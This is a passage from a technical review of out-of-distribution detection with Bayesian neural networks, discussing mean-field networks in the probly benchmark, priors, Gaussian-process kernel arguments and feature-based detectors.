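$D$ equals the number of samples if they all agree and falls towards 1 as one of them dominates. Suppose two samples give the predicted class logits of 10 and 20, and the other nine classes have logits of zero. Both samples give the predicted class a probability above 0.999, so the mutual information is almost zero, but $D$ is 1.8 instead of 2.

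This score and two variants were often much better than mutual information, and otherwise equal to it, on mean-field networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they only matched predictive entropy. For the CIFAR-10 network, Raina also multiplied the standard deviations in the last layer by 100 after training to get more variation between samples, so the learned variances alone were evidently too small.

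### Accuracy and the prior

The score cannot fully explain the mean-field network's worse results on CIFAR-10, because the network still did worse on selective prediction, which ranks its predictions by predictive entropy. Either it made more mistakes, or its entropy was worse at identifying them.

The benchmark's active learning test suggests that the mean-field network makes more mistakes than an ordinary network. Each ResNet-18 started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and received another 1,000 in each of nine rounds. The mean-field network, with images selected by its own uncertainty, had an average accuracy of 78.3% or 78.4%, depending on the uncertainty score. An ordinary network that received random images reached 79.4%. The gap may be different with the full training set, which is much larger.

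The prior is one possible cause. A standard deviation of 0.5 is very wide for a ResNet-18, whose largest layers sum 4,608 products for each output. Under a common initialisation rule, the weights of such a layer would start with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If their standard deviation were 0.5, inputs of size 1 would give each output noise with a standard deviation of 34.

The KL term pushes the variances in that direction, and in a ResNet-18 it can outweigh even the gain from perfect predictions. Training with the full KL term would therefore favour far noisier weights and a worse fit. Scaling the term down would give a tempered posterior, whose quality depends on the scaling factor. Hofman and colleagues used one prior per dataset for the single mean-field network and report results for the ten priors only in combination, so it is unclear how much a better prior would have helped.

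On ImageNet, the prior and the initial means were both centred on the pretrained weights, as in MOPED. That probably explains why the mean-field network lost so little there. It began as a good classifier with very small variances and may not have moved far from that point in 20 passes.

### How this fits with the gains from IVON

IVON had a higher AUROC than SGD on SVHN and Flowers102 in Shen and colleagues' experiments. This does not contradict the new benchmark, because *probly* follows Blundell and colleagues' method, which did worse than IVON in those experiments. Standard ResNets like those in *probly* also rely on batch normalisation, which Shen and colleagues avoided and which may have hurt the mean-field networks in the new benchmark.

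The two comparisons also use different baselines. The ResNet-18 has about 40 times as many weights as Shen and colleagues' ResNet-20 and is a stronger point estimate, which leaves less to improve. IVON's advantage is also uncertain, since Singh and colleagues found that it performed worse than SGD on SVHN with nearly the same network.

Older studies also typically found small, unreliable gains. *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee, 2020) compared an ordinary network with SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and two other methods. The Bayesian methods were only sometimes better, and then marginally. SWAG offered the best balance between classification and OOD detection. Even a small overlap between the familiar and OOD classes lowered the best models' scores.

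The *probly* tables have no row for mean-only predictions, so they cannot show whether the means or the variances caused the variational network's worse results. A network whose means are worse than the point estimate's could score worse on every measure even if its variances were helpful. Scoring mean-only predictions by entropy would settle this without further training.

### Would the exact posterior do better?

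Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that Bayes' rule does not guarantee that exact inference would detect unfamiliar images. The mean-field approximation is therefore not necessarily to blame when a network fails to detect them. Suppose a model allows only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ generated the data. If each observation is ten times as likely under $g$, five observations reduce the probability of $h$ from one half to about 0.00001. The posterior then has almost no uncertainty at any input, including those unlike anything in the training set.

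Real networks can represent far more functions, but their posterior is likewise uncertain about an unfamiliar input only if the prior allows functions that agree on the training data and disagree on that input. The architecture and the prior on the weights together determine which functions are allowed.

To study this without approximation error, Henning and colleagues turned to infinitely wide networks. With a suitable Gaussian prior on the weights, such a network becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions defined by a kernel $k(x,x')$, the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. For regression, the exact posterior variance at a new input $x_*$ is

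$$\sigma^2(x_*)=k(x_*,x_*)-\sum_{i}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the training inputs and the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the data. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the training data.

The popular RBF kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2l^2)$, behaves as one would hope, because its prior variance is 1 everywhere and a training point reduces the variance only nearby. With a single training point, $l=1$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the posterior variance is 0.01 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and above 0.999 at a distance of 3. The posterior variance therefore works almost like an estimate of how densely the training data cover each region.

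The prior variance under a ReLU network's kernel depends on the length of the input, and the covariances do not simply fall with distance. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, halving the input halves the output under every weight setting, so the variance at $x/2$ is always a quarter of the variance at $x$. The output is therefore less uncertain for a training image at half brightness than for the original, and it has no uncertainty for a completely black image.

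### Tests on points and digits

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) extended the argument and the experiments. On two clusters of points in a plane, the RBF kernel was uncertain everywhere except near the data, while an infinitely wide ReLU network was not. On two concentric rings, ReLU networks were not highly uncertain in the centre or in the gap between the rings. The failure does not depend on infinite width, because small finite networks sampled with HMC closely resembled their infinite counterparts. A two-class version of the first problem gave the same result.

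Changing the architecture to use cosine activations, which give a kernel close to the RBF kernel, helped the uncertainty follow the data. The prior on the weights also affected the uncertainty. In a one-dimensional regression, networks fitted the data well whether or not the prior variance shrank with their width, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different.

The results on images are less clear. D'Angelo and Henning trained on pairs of MNIST digits, with 1,000 images per pair. They treated the two labels as the numbers $-1$ and $+1$ so that inference stayed exact, and used the remaining digits and Fashion-MNIST as OOD images.

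| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, $l=1$ | 99.4% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, $l=5$ | 99.5% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.9% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Cosine, wide prior | 99.0% | 0.895 | 0.973 |

The ReLU network, which did badly in the plane, is the best of the four at detecting clothing. On the other digits, the difference between it and the better alternatives is much smaller than the variation between digit pairs. The RBF kernel loses its advantage because pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity between images. With a small $l$, it flags many new examples of the training digits as OOD, and with a large $l$, it misses some OOD images. The ReLU network is not reliable either, since its uncertainty is far higher for one test digit from the training classes than for one of the clothing images. But these results show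 that a prior can look unsuitable in two dimensions and still work on an easy image task.

D'Angelo and Henning also see a conflict between detection and generalisation. A prior that supports good predictions on unfamiliar inputs leaves the posterior less uncertain about them. In their example with periodic data, a prior over periodic functions has a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. Its predictions are also confident far outside the training range, because it extends the pattern there.

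So OOD scores cannot measure how well a method approximates the posterior unless we know how the exact posterior would score. The mean-field network's weaker results in *probly* are evidence that it detects OOD inputs poorly, but not that it approximates the posterior poorly, because a closer approximation could score higher or lower.

### Replies

The argument shows only that exact inference can fail at OOD detection, and in practice it sometimes succeeds. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to approximate the exact posterior closely on CIFAR-10, and their networks were good at OOD detection.

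One response is to choose the prior over functions directly. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat inference as finding a posterior over functions and report reliable uncertainty estimates from a scalable version. D'Angelo and Henning had already pointed out that earlier methods of this type require choosing the inputs on which to enforce the prior, and that choosing them well for OOD detection comes close to training on OOD examples.

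Weight uncertainty may also be more useful when training data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using at most 5,000 training images, a tenth or less of the usual training set. The Bayesian scores outperformed their deterministic counterparts. Because the training sets were so small, this does not conflict with the *probly* results on the full datasets.

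### Scores from features and logits

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made the highest class probability the standard baseline for OOD detection. Other detectors for point-estimate networks use the logits or the features from the layer before them, and need only one pass per image.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method from Mukhoti and colleagues, fits a Gaussian to the training features of each class. An image counts as unfamiliar if its features have low density under all of these Gaussians. The network needs an extra constraint during training to keep different images apart in feature space. In *probly*, the method's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.899 on near-OOD and 0.935 on far-OOD images. It did better than the mean-field network while using a hundredth as many passes, and about as well as the deep ensemble scored by mutual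 information. On ImageNet, it reached 0.798 on far-OOD images but only 0.681 on near-OOD ones, well below both the ordinary and the mean-field network.

Raina reports that the highest logit has outperformed the highest probability on datasets with many classes. The softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so an image with logits of 12 and 10 gets the same two probabilities as one with 4 and 2, even though their highest logits are 12 and 4. *probly* does not yet include the highest-logit score or the related energy score, so a point estimate may be able to do better than the benchmark's ordinary network.

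*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) rejects both uncertainty scores and feature scores. Uncertainty scores measure how uncertain the network's choice among the training classes is, and feature scores measure how unusual the image's features are. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. A classifier of cats and lorries may label a lynx a cat with high confidence, and the lynx's features may look typical, because the classifier was never trained to tell the two animals apart. Weight variances would help detect the lynx only if the sampled networks gave different predictions for it.
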